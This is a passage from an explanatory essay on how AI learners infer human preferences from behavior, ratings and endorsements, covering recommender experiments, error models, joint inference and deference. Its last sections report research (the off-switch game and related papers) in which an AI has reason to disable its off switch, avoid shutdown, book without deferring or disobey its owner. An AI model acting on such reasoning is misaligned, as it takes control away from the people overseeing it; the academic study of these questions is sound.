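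In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave the same two answers about the 42 articles. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be recommended the article with the highest predicted "actual" rating, the one with the highest predicted "ideal" rating, or a random one of the ten. Participants could then choose between the recommended article and a random one of the ten, but everyone read the recommended article and answered questions about it regardless of their choice.

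Both systems beat random recommendations on every measure. To compare the two, the researchers looked only at the 2,504 participants in the two personalized groups for whom the systems would have picked different articles.

| Outcome (ratings out of 7 unless marked) | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
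| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and the researchers had predicted the direction of each. The only prediction that failed was that people who got the "actual" article would be more likely to read similar articles in future. The results were similar for people who had chosen to read the article and people who hadn't.

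People chose the "ideal" articles less often and enjoyed them less, but they thought better of the articles and of the service. The clearest example was that the "ideal" system was more likely than the "actual" system to recommend personal finance tips and less likely to recommend a story about a celebrity-style paternity scandal.

This is good evidence that people don't judge recommendations by enjoyment alone, but it doesn't show that "ideal" recommendations make people better off. "Better off" is a self-report, so the measure favors endorsement. Self-reports don't always favor people's ideals, since people reported enjoying the "actual" articles more. But someone who says they would ideally read finance tips will probably also say that the tips did them good, and they can say so before saving any money. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment had the opposite problem, because its measure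 favored behavior.

The experiment also didn't really compare demonstrations with endorsements, because the "actual" system learned from what people said they wanted too. The main behavior the researchers observed was which article people picked, and 60% chose a random article over the "ideal" one. Nobody had to pay for the service either.

The "ideal" system was also better at its task than the "actual" system was. When the researchers simulated recommendations for the 898 training participants, the two systems picked different articles for 448 of them. Those 448 people rated the "ideal" article 14.8 points higher than the "actual" one on how much they would ideally want to read it, but only 4.4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to read it. A better predictor of actual wants might therefore have made the results closer.

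### Why longer sessions can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a mathematical model to show how a well-meaning platform can go wrong by following behavior. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. A refill is probably welcome if the bowl held salad.

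In the model, each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2." After each post or video, system 1 wants another with probability *p*, and then the user carries on automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides. It gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability *q*. Time spent on an item could have gone to something else worth *W*. A session therefore has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item on average, for an expected 1/(1 − *q*) items. Then system 1 may keep the user there for an expected *p*/(1 − *p*) more items, each of which costs *W*. For a user who visits at all, this gives:

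Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose that *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. The formulas give the following results for four kinds of content.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on system 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Moderate pull | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Strong pull | 0.71 | 0.80 | 7.5 | 0 |
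| No pull, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.87 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

Sessions last equally long in the last two rows, but the user gains nothing from one and a good deal from the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these cases apart. If it keeps increasing the pull, sessions get longer until the user expects to lose by visiting and quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull varies, the content that maximizes session length leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

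Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly assume, rather than show, that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. Someone who thinks the chip-eating self has an equal claim would need a different definition of benefit. They show that if people are divided in this way, behavior during a session can't reveal how much they benefit, though other behavior can. In the model, system 2 decides whether to visit, so deleting an app is a sign of what the thoughtful self wants. Appealing to impulse isn't always harmful in the model. In another of its examples, more tempting content is also more valuable, and the user benefits from extra temptation up to a point.

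### Ranking tweets by what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of division on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users. One contained the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, ranked by predicted engagement such as replies and retweets. The other contained the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

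Overall, users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). So engagement roughly matched stated preferences for tweets in general and differed from them mainly on politics.

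The researchers then simulated a third feed by picking, from each user's roughly twenty tweets, the ten that the user most wanted. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the algorithm's feed. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two feeds in how users felt about either side after reading the tweets.

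This may be bad for political debate, but it doesn't show that the feed got users' preferences wrong, since people may want to avoid their opponents even after thinking about it. The result counts against the hope that endorsements will generally be more broad-minded than clicks. Milli and colleagues note that a study of Facebook found the opposite pattern for groups defined by race or religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group.

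The simulation was exploratory, and about half of its tweets came from the engagement algorithm. Users may have been open to civil tweets from opponents that rarely appeared among the twenty they were asked about. A variation that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile one greatly reduced attacks on opponents without showing users more of their own side. Users' quick answers about each tweet are also closer to momentary approval than to reflective preferences.

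### Newer studies of feeds and values

Since 2025, researchers have begun asking people about their values instead of about single posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared two feeds on X (formerly Twitter) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), 715 users completed a survey covering 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers scored posts on the same values and found that X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that fit them.

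One reason is that people reply to posts that annoy them, and the algorithm treats replies as a sign of interest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes the paper's finding that Democrats in particular confront such posts by replying, and then get more of them. A defender of conduct could fairly say that the algorithm misinterprets replies and that a better model of behavior could fix this. Some users may also enjoy the argument. A survey about humility and hedonism can't show whether they do, because someone may value tolerance highly and still want to argue with intolerant people.

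*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) presents a system that lets users choose the values used to rank their feed. In two controlled experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users could produce feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds. These results show that the controls work, but not whether people would still be glad to have them six months later.

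For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed. The participants judged their feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than one designed to maximize engagement. But the researchers had chosen only people who already showed a gap between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with. Participants also built the feed for an imaginary user, to reduce the pressure to look good, but people may choose worthier news for someone else than they would want for themselves.

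Live tests over longer periods would be more informative. Northwestern (2026) reports a two-month test with weekly surveys in which a redesigned feed reduced toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. However, the designers chose what to demote, including toxic posts and very frequent posters, so the test provides little evidence about following each user's own endorsements. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that its team knew of little or no published research on how users' experience of recommender systems changes over time, and that very few of the team's own users took part in its weekly surveys.

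Low response rates are a serious problem for a learner that depends on endorsements. A platform records everyone's behavior, but only some people give ratings, and they may not be typical.

### Why self-reports cannot simply replace behavior

In *Human bias in algorithm design*, a 2023 comment, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues agree with much of the case against following behavior. They distinguish "wants," which are immediately rewarding, from "shoulds," which are better in the long run. Netflix users, for example, tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. The comment also cites an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, the users spent 22% less time on Facebook and reported greater well-being, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit.

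Even so, Morewedge and colleagues write that "fully replacing user behaviour with stated preferences is not a solution," because people often can't explain their preferences. That reason, like Nisbett and Wilson's studies, has less force against a learner that only asks people which of two options is better.

Comparing options still leaves some difficulties. Morewedge and colleagues point out that someone may value learning about the economy but feel that sports news is all they can handle after work. If a news app asks them at breakfast which article they want, they may sincerely pick the one on economics and then be too tired to read it that evening. Reading sports news instead could be a lapse, or it could be what they would recommend to anyone that tired. Morewedge and colleagues suggest models that combine stated preferences with behavior, which would require some account of the errors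 in each.

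## The case for treating both as fallible evidence

A commuter's preference about gaps presumably affects both how they drive and what they approve of as a passenger. Other factors also affect these, such as haste when they drive and vanity when they say what they approve of. Supporters of joint inference therefore treat driving and approval as two imperfect measurements of one preference, and want the learner to infer that preference from both.

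They can also argue that the other positions already rest on rather extreme assumptions about error. A learner that follows only demonstrations in effect sets β to 0 for endorsements, as if people approved of rides at random, and one that follows only endorsements does the same for behavior. Few people would defend either assumption if it were stated explicitly. The driving experiment counts against both, since driving and approval agreed for a sizable minority of the students.

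### How the evidence combines

Joint inference takes four steps:

1. List the candidate reward functions and give each a prior probability.
2. Write an error model for each source, which gives the probability of each drive or rating under each candidate.
3. For each candidate, multiply the prior by the probabilities of everything the person did and said.
4. Divide each result by the total, so that they add up to 1.

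Each candidate has to account for both the driving and the ratings, so the two sources share a reward function and differ only in their error models. Jeon and colleagues give the general form. They apply the Boltzmann model to each piece of evidence, with its own set of options and its own β, and multiply the results:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | R) = P(c₁ | R) × … × P(cₙ | R)

To cover evidence other than rides and routes, Jeon and colleagues add a "grounding," a rule that translates each option into behavior that a reward function can score. Suppose a person switches off a robot when they could have left it alone. Leaving it alone translates into whatever the robot was about to do, and switching it off translates into what it had done so far, followed by standing still. The learner can then infer that standing still was probably better. They call any evidence that fits this pattern a reward-rational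 choice. They extend the idea to a spotless carpet, which suggests that people have been walking around it, and even to the kind of feedback a person gives. Someone who switches a robot off could have nudged it instead, so they probably thought a nudge wouldn't be enough.

The formula can go wrong in at least two ways. The learner has to guess which options a driver was considering, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse inference. For example, a driver who leaves a short gap because a van is blocking the next lane had fewer maneuvers to choose from than the learner assumes. The multiplication also assumes that errors are independent, given the reward function. If a single habit leads a driver to leave short gaps on ten mornings, the formula counts one repeated error as ten separate choices.

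### The same driver under three error models

In an invented example, a driver prefers either short gaps or long gaps, and the learner initially considers both equally likely. The preferred gap is worth 1 and the other 0. The driver leaves a short gap on eight drives out of ten, then rides as a passenger and endorses the long gap once. The learner uses β = 1 for the drives and β = 2 for the endorsement, on the assumption that people judge more carefully than they drive.

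If every error is independent, each short-gap drive multiplies the odds in favor of short gaps by e, or about 2.7, and each long-gap drive divides them by e. Eight short-gap drives and two long-gap drives bring the odds to e^6, or about 403 to 1. The endorsement divides those odds by e^2, or about 7.4. That leaves e^4, or about 55 to 1, so the learner is 98% confident that the driver wants short gaps.

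Now suppose the learner allows a 50% chance that a single habit produced all ten drives, one that leads to a short gap 80% of the time whatever the driver prefers. The habit would produce this exact series of drives with probability 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, or 0.0067. Without the habit, the probability is 0.0059 for a driver who prefers short gaps and 0.000015 for one who prefers long gaps. Averaging the two possibilities gives 0.0063 for short and 0.0034 for long. The ten drives now favor short gaps by only 1.9 to 1, which is too little to outweigh the endorsement, so the total becomes 3.9 to 1 for long gaps.

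The endorsement may have a similar problem. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the driver would endorse the long gap whatever their preference, perhaps to seem careful. A driver who prefers long gaps then endorses them with probability 0.98, and one who prefers short gaps does so with probability 0.82. The endorsement now favors long gaps by only 1.2 to 1, and the combined odds return to 1.6 to 1 for short gaps.

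| What the learner assumes about errors | Ten drives | One endorsement | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 403 to 1 for short | 7.4 to 1 for long | 55 to 1 for short |
| A habit may explain the drives | 1.9 to 1 for short | 7.4 to 1 for long | 3.9 to 1 for long |
| A habit may explain the drives, and a fixed answer the endorsement | 1.9 to 1 for short | 1.2 to 1 for long | 1.6 to 1 for short |

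The driver did and said the same things in all three rows. Only the error models changed, and the answer changed twice.

Moderate assumptions can change the answer too. If the learner takes the endorsement at face value, a 12% chance of the habit is enough to make it favor long gaps. If the chance of the habit is 50%, the learner switches back to short gaps once the chance of a fixed answer passes 43%. A designer could easily pick a number on either side of these thresholds with little evidence for it.

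More driving data wouldn't help. If the driver left short gaps on 80 of 100 drives, the drives would favor short gaps by about 1.3 to 1, less than after ten drives. The habit predicts short gaps 80% of the time, whereas a driver who prefers them with β = 1 leaves them only 73% of the time. As the drives accumulate, the habit becomes the better explanation, and habitual drives carry no information about what the driver wants. If the errors were independent, the same 100 drives would favor short gaps by e^60 to 1.

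The anti-paternalist who objected to the grocery assistant may object here too, since a designer who blames bad habits for much of what people do can give most of a person's behavior almost no weight. Supporters of joint inference can reply that the designer at least has to state that belief, and a similar one about vanity, as numbers that other people can dispute. But they then concede that considering more sources doesn't let a learner avoid the question of how people err.

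### Detecting temptation from behavior

The habit in the example left no evidence of what the driver wanted, but some errors do leave such evidence, and a learner with the right error model can find it without any endorsements.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built such a model for temptation. They point out that a learner could predict a reluctant smoker's behavior very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

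Their model uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value shrinks with delay. In the simplest form, the value of a reward *d* days away is divided by 1 + *d*. A person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow then values the options at 100 and 55, and takes the $100. If the payments are instead 30 and 31 days away, their values are 3.23 and 3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

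The researchers simulated people walking around a small map to find lunch. One prefers the vegetarian café and takes the shortest route to it, but gives in to temptation when she passes a donut shop. They call her "naive" because she didn't expect to be tempted. A "sophisticated" walker with similar preferences expects the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. Neither route makes sense for someone who simply wants donuts, because the naive walker passes a turning to a closer donut shop and the sophisticated walker goes out of her way to reach the café.

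The learner considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting and random noise, and uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain the walks. In one test it saw a person have lunch three times, twice at a donut shop and once at the café by the longer route. It assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. A version of the learner that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for donuts and explained the trip to the café as noise.

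So a learner can sometimes identify a habit that a person would disown, even when the person usually gives in to it. But a 59% probability is weak support, and it depends on the prior. It rose when the researchers used a prior that made high levels of random noise less likely.

Evans and colleagues also showed the three lunches to 50 people, and 54% thought that the person preferred the café. The researchers count this as majority agreement with their model, but 27 out of 50 is about what would be expected by chance. In another experiment, people saw a single walk and were told nothing about the walker's history or knowledge. They explained the route by temptation less often than by a false belief, such as not knowing about a closer donut shop, or by a plain preference for one shop over another. The model ranked these explanations similarly. Agreement with onlookers is also an odd test for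 a method meant to correct for human error, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

If a commuter took a slower road to avoid the stretch where they always tailgate, this kind of learner would have evidence that they would rather not tailgate. It would get no such evidence from a commuter who tailgates out of settled habit.

### Why behavior cannot choose the error model

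A learner that starts with no view about how people err can't work it out from their behavior, however much it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner," which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. The learner sees only the behavior, and for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

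The driver from the worked example can illustrate this. Suppose the learner has watched so many drives that it knows the driver leaves short gaps exactly 80% of the time. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- The driver prefers short gaps and chooses with β = 1.39.
- The driver prefers either short or long gaps, but drives entirely out of habit.
- The driver prefers long gaps and chooses with β = −1.39, so they tend to pick the option they like less.

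All three predict the same drives, so observing more driving can't distinguish them. Watching people in new situations resolves some of the usual ambiguities in IRL, but not necessarily this one, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. They add that a learner with no assumptions about the planner can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, it can't rule out a reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

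Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner can't rule out absurd explanations, such as that someone always prefers the gap they don't choose, just by favoring simple ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. Some useless explanations are almost that short. One is that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way. Another is that, at every moment, the person wants to do exactly what they are doing.

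A sensible explanation needs more detail, because it has to describe the person's biases. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account would have to say how strong that effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if a learner found the sensible explanation, another would fit the person's behavior equally well, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and always acts to get as little of what they want as possible. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in this way adds very little to the program's length.

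The result has limits. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The analysis also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely. And it covers a learner whose only starting assumption is that simpler explanations are more likely, whereas people start with more. Because we often agree when we judge each other's motives, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, so a designer has to build some of them into the learner.

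Fairly modest assumptions may be enough for some purposes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a person who is still learning to act well, and assume only that the person improves. In one version, the person's average shortfall from the best fixed way of acting shrinks toward zero. In another, their choices gradually settle into the Boltzmann pattern. They prove guarantees for several methods of inferring the person's reward function, and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

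Once a designer has narrowed the options, data can also help choose among those that remain. In the second row of the worked example, the learner initially assigned a 50% probability to the driver acting out of habit. The ten drives raised this to 69%, and the endorsement raised it to 90%, because a driver who acts on a preference for short gaps would be unlikely to endorse long ones. But the learner could draw this conclusion only because its hypotheses did not include drivers who tend to pick the option they like less.

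### What endorsements add, and why they need an error model too

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who decides to stay in the game. She may want to win the money and think that her cards are better. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to stay in.

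If a player tells a friend after a game that she had been hoping to lose, the friend learns something her moves couldn't reveal. An endorsement can help a value learner in the same way. It usually has different causes from the behavior, so the habit that makes a commuter follow too closely probably doesn't also make them rate a ride with a longer gap highly. A commuter who says "I tailgate when I'm late, and I wish I didn't" gives evidence about both what they want and how to interpret their driving.

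*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if each of two sources rules out some reward functions that the other allows, combining them leaves fewer possibilities than either source alone. But the paper also reports that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities when they all concern one environment, and suggests collecting data from several environments. For the commuter, this would mean rating rides on unfamiliar roads as well as replays of the usual drive to work.

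However, giving an endorsement is also a behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too. A driver who wants long gaps and says so gives the same answer as a driver who wants short gaps but always says "long" to look careful. To tell them apart, the learner again has to assume something about how people answer.

A value learner can't solve this problem by asking people how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann review evidence that such judgments vary between cultures and between people in the same culture, and that one person's judgments can change. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in a well-known puzzle about gambles were rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. In other research, the order of the questions affected what people said about their own values. A learner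 that adopted a person's view of their own mistakes would therefore be relying partly on how someone asked the question.

An error model for endorsements should at least allow for vanity, ignorance of consequences and a change of situation. It should also allow for errors that affect both demonstrations and endorsements. A driver who underestimates how far a car travels before it stops may follow other cars too closely and sincerely approve of a car that does the same. A learner that ignored such shared errors would become very confident because the two sources agree, although both reflect the same mistake.

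### Recent experiments with several kinds of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. They trained a separate reward model on each kind and averaged the models' predictions. With one simulated running robot, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. With a walking robot, it did no better than a typical single kind. Adding noise also hurt some kinds of feedback more than others, which is a reason not to give them all the same β.

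Many of the same researchers then replaced averaging with joint inference. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) gave a learner simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, and "stops," in which a supervisor interrupts behavior that has gone wrong for too long. The learner had a separate error model for each kind of feedback. On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is roughly the best possible, averaging separately trained models scored between 47 and 94 on four tasks, and joint inference scored above 90 on all of them.

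They also tested what happens when an error model is wrong. On two simple grid tasks, they made one kind of feedback less reliable than the learner assumed or, for stops, changed how readily the supervisor interrupted. When the error model for comparisons, ratings or stops was wrong, the learner kept at least 90% of its performance because the other sources made up for it. When the error model for demonstrations was wrong, it kept only 38% on one task and 50% on the other. Making all four error models wrong at once reduced performance by about the same amount. These figures are rough, since each comes from ten runs whose results varied widely.

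The learner had only one demonstration on each of these tasks, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. So trusting a single demonstration too much did more harm than trusting dozens of ratings too much. This is probably because a demonstration contains many actions and the error model counts each one as a separate choice, just as the worked example at first did with the ten drives.

This is useful evidence about the danger of overconfidence, but it doesn't show how well joint inference handles the conflict between driving and approval. In both papers, programs generated all the feedback from a known reward function and added errors, mostly random. Neither paper simulated a person who drives one way out of habit but approves of another out of vanity. Baur and colleagues leave real human feedback, with its systematic biases and inconsistencies, to future work.

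### Staying uncertain when the sources conflict

If the error models are probably wrong and nobody knows how, a learner could treat a conflict between sources as a warning and become less confident. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) develop this idea in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say so only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in when the cake is there. A learner that trusts her words and one that trusts her choices would confidently reach opposite conclusions about what she wants, so at least one of them would be wrong.

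Multiplying the probabilities from the two sources can make a learner overconfident. In an invented case, a driver's behavior gives 90% to short gaps, just under 10% to medium gaps and 0.01% to long gaps, and their endorsements give the same figures in reverse. If the prior is even, multiplication makes the learner 98% confident in medium gaps. That is the right conclusion if both error models are correct. But if one of them is badly wrong, the learner is nearly certain of an answer that neither source made likely.

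Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method called Multitask Inverse Reward Design, or MIRD. It starts with two finished reward functions, one from each source, and then:

1. picks a random proportion, such as 30% toast and 70% cake;
2. simulates a set of behavior in that proportion, with some of it pursuing one reward function and the rest pursuing the other;
3. uses IRL to find a single reward function that explains the whole set;
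4. repeats this many times and keeps all of the results as possibilities.

The learner ends up with a range of reward functions, each leading to behavior between what the two sources recommend. Where the sources agree on some aspect of behavior, every reward function in the range leads to that behavior. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that acting on any of these reward functions is never worse, by the person's true reward function, than acting on the worse of the two original ones. But a learner that does no better than the worse source may still do quite badly.

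The researchers tested MIRD in a simulated kitchen, with an agent that tries not to close off options it may need later. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. One source assigned a value of 3 to cake and 1 to pasta, and the other assigned 3 to toast and 1 to pasta. The agent made dough, which is useful for both cake and toast.

But both sources could be partly wrong. If Alice praises toast only to impress people and eats cake only in moments of weakness, she might be happiest with pasta, and the agent has used up the flour. For each food, a more cautious version of the method can take the value from either source, so it allows for the possibility that Alice cares only about pasta. With that version, the agent left the flour alone and cooked nothing.

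This is the drawback of staying uncertain. The more ways the sources could be wrong, the fewer actions are safe under all of them. In another test, both sources favored cake, and most of the methods compared made it. The exception made nothing, because its uncertainty was broad enough to include the possibility that Alice dislikes cake. In a further test, where one source favored only cake and the other only toast, even MIRD sometimes left the agent doing nothing when it could have made dough.

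A kitchen robot can stop at the dough when it is unsure, but a car in traffic has to leave some gap on every drive. A medium gap may suit neither a driver who wants short gaps nor one who wants long ones. Uncertainty is much more useful to a learner that can find out which of its sources was wrong, and asking the person is often the quickest way.

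## The case for asking and deferring

A car that has detected the conflict could ask the commuter about it: "You usually leave a short gap, but you gave your highest rating to a ride with long gaps. Which would you like from now on?" Supporters of deference think the learner should show people the discrepancy, ask them to settle it, and follow their answer even if its own estimate differs.

The commuter's answer has some advantages over a rating. They give it knowing about the discrepancy, and they will have to live with the result, so it isn't the consequence-free approval that defenders of conduct distrust. They can also say things that no rating could express, such as wanting long gaps unless they are late. But for the same reasons, the answer would also be useful to a learner that combines evidence. A deferential learner instead treats the answer as a decision and doesn't weigh it against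 twenty years of driving.

Two arguments support asking and deferring, and people often treat them as one. The argument from authority is that the commuter has the right to decide because it is their life. The argument from information is that the commuter probably knows something the car has not learned. Both support the same action in most everyday cases, but the argument from information weakens as the car learns more about the commuter.

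### The argument from authority

A surgeon may be better than a patient at predicting whether the patient will be glad to have had an operation, but still needs the patient's consent. By the same reasoning, the commuter's time and comfort are theirs to manage, so the car should do what they decide even if it correctly predicts they would be happier with something else.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) study how AI decision support affects domain-specific autonomy, people's capacity to govern their own actions within a particular area of skill. Driving is one such area, and a car that decides how its owner travels without asking takes over part of that autonomy, even if it chooses well. The essay *Interpretive Authority* raises a similar concern about conversational AI, arguing that we should ask whether people keep authority over the meaning of their own inner states, as well as whether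 the AI is correct. A car that told the commuter "you don't really want long gaps, you just like to think of yourself as careful" might be right, but it would still be claiming that authority.

Unlike the anti-paternalist case for following conduct, this argument protects what people decide, which may differ from what they do.

The argument has limits. The driver in front never agreed to a short gap, so the commuter's authority over their own life doesn't settle how much risk the car may impose on others. People also make conflicting decisions. If a smoker tells an assistant in January to refuse any order for cigarettes and then orders some in March, letting the smoker's decision stand could mean either obeying the order or refusing it. The smoker could avoid this ambiguity by deciding in January how hard it should be to change their mind, for example by requiring a day's wait.

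A decision may also be limited evidence of what a person prefers. If the commuter chooses short gaps, the car should leave short gaps, but it hasn't necessarily learned that the commuter prefers them. It would be unwise to infer that the commuter also wants fast cornering.

### The argument from information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and give a person the chance to switch it off before it acts. A robot that is certain of its objective generally has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. The robot in the game instead tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. If the person switches it off, that is evidence that the proposed action was bad.

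In an invented example, a car is considering whether to change a commuter's short gaps to long ones. The change is worth +2 to the commuter with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3, and leaving things alone is worth 0. If the car makes the change without asking, the expected value is:

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5

If the car asks first and the commuter never makes a mistake, they allow the change when it is good and veto it when it is bad:

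0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring to a person who always chooses correctly is never worse than acting alone. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is highly confident.

Now suppose that the commuter gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the change is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

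0.7 × 2 × (1 − ε) + 0.3 × (−3) × ε = 1.4 − 2.3ε

This is better than 0.5 only while ε is below about 39%.

Permission is an endorsement, so anything that distorts endorsements raises ε. The direction of the distortion matters too. A commuter who wants to seem careful may agree to long gaps whether or not they want them. Asking them is then worth 0.5, the same as not asking. If the car proposed short gaps, with the same values and probabilities, this commuter would always refuse. Deferring would then be worth 0, so the car would do better by acting alone.

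Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that deference makes sense only if the person is good enough at choosing. In their example, an autonomous car is driving a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, and nobody sensible would want it to offer the child a way to switch it off. Their model of human error is fairly optimistic, since they assume that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. But someone who doesn't know the consequences of a choice may well make a serious mistake.

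*Human Control* (2023) gives one set of conditions that guarantees that this kind of learner follows shutdown requests. The conditions include that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the learner knows everything the person has observed. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find that if the person lacks some of the AI's information, the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. In this game, more communication never lowers their shared expected payoff, which supports showing people the discrepancy before they answer, but a limited amount of communication can make the AI defer less often.

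Asking is also different from deferring. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would want it. Booking right away is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an Alice who never errs is worth 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without deferring. Such errors could come from a bad connection, but Neth also mentions lying and self-deception, which are harder to fix.

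Under standard assumptions, Rob could still ask at no expected loss, as long as asking itself has no drawbacks and Rob is allowed to ignore the answer. At an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever Alice said. The argument from information therefore gives a learner a reason to listen to people, but perhaps not to obey them.

### When an inferring learner beats an obedient one

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots whose owner gives them an order at every step. The obedient robot always follows the latest order. The other robot infers its owner's preferences from all the orders so far, then takes the action that best fits them.

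If the owner never errs, an inferring robot can do no better than obey. If the owner sometimes errs and the robot has a correct model of how, the best inferring robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one at every step, and better overall. It gains by pooling evidence across orders, so one careless order counts for little against fifty sensible ones. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, the inferring robot's advantage grew as the orders accumulated. It also disobeyed more, until it followed only the orders that were best for the owner. Owners who made more mistakes eventually gained more from a disobedient robot, but the gains took longer to arrive.

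These results depend on which features the robot's model includes. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that the owner cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than the obedient robot. Suppose a commuter asks for long gaps because their passenger has just had surgery and hard braking hurts. A car whose model includes only travel time and fuel may treat the request as a mistake and ignore it, or infer that the commuter likes arriving late. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage in the simulations: the robot became more obedient than it needed to be but still outperformed the obedient one. Designers should therefore probably include too many features rather than too few.

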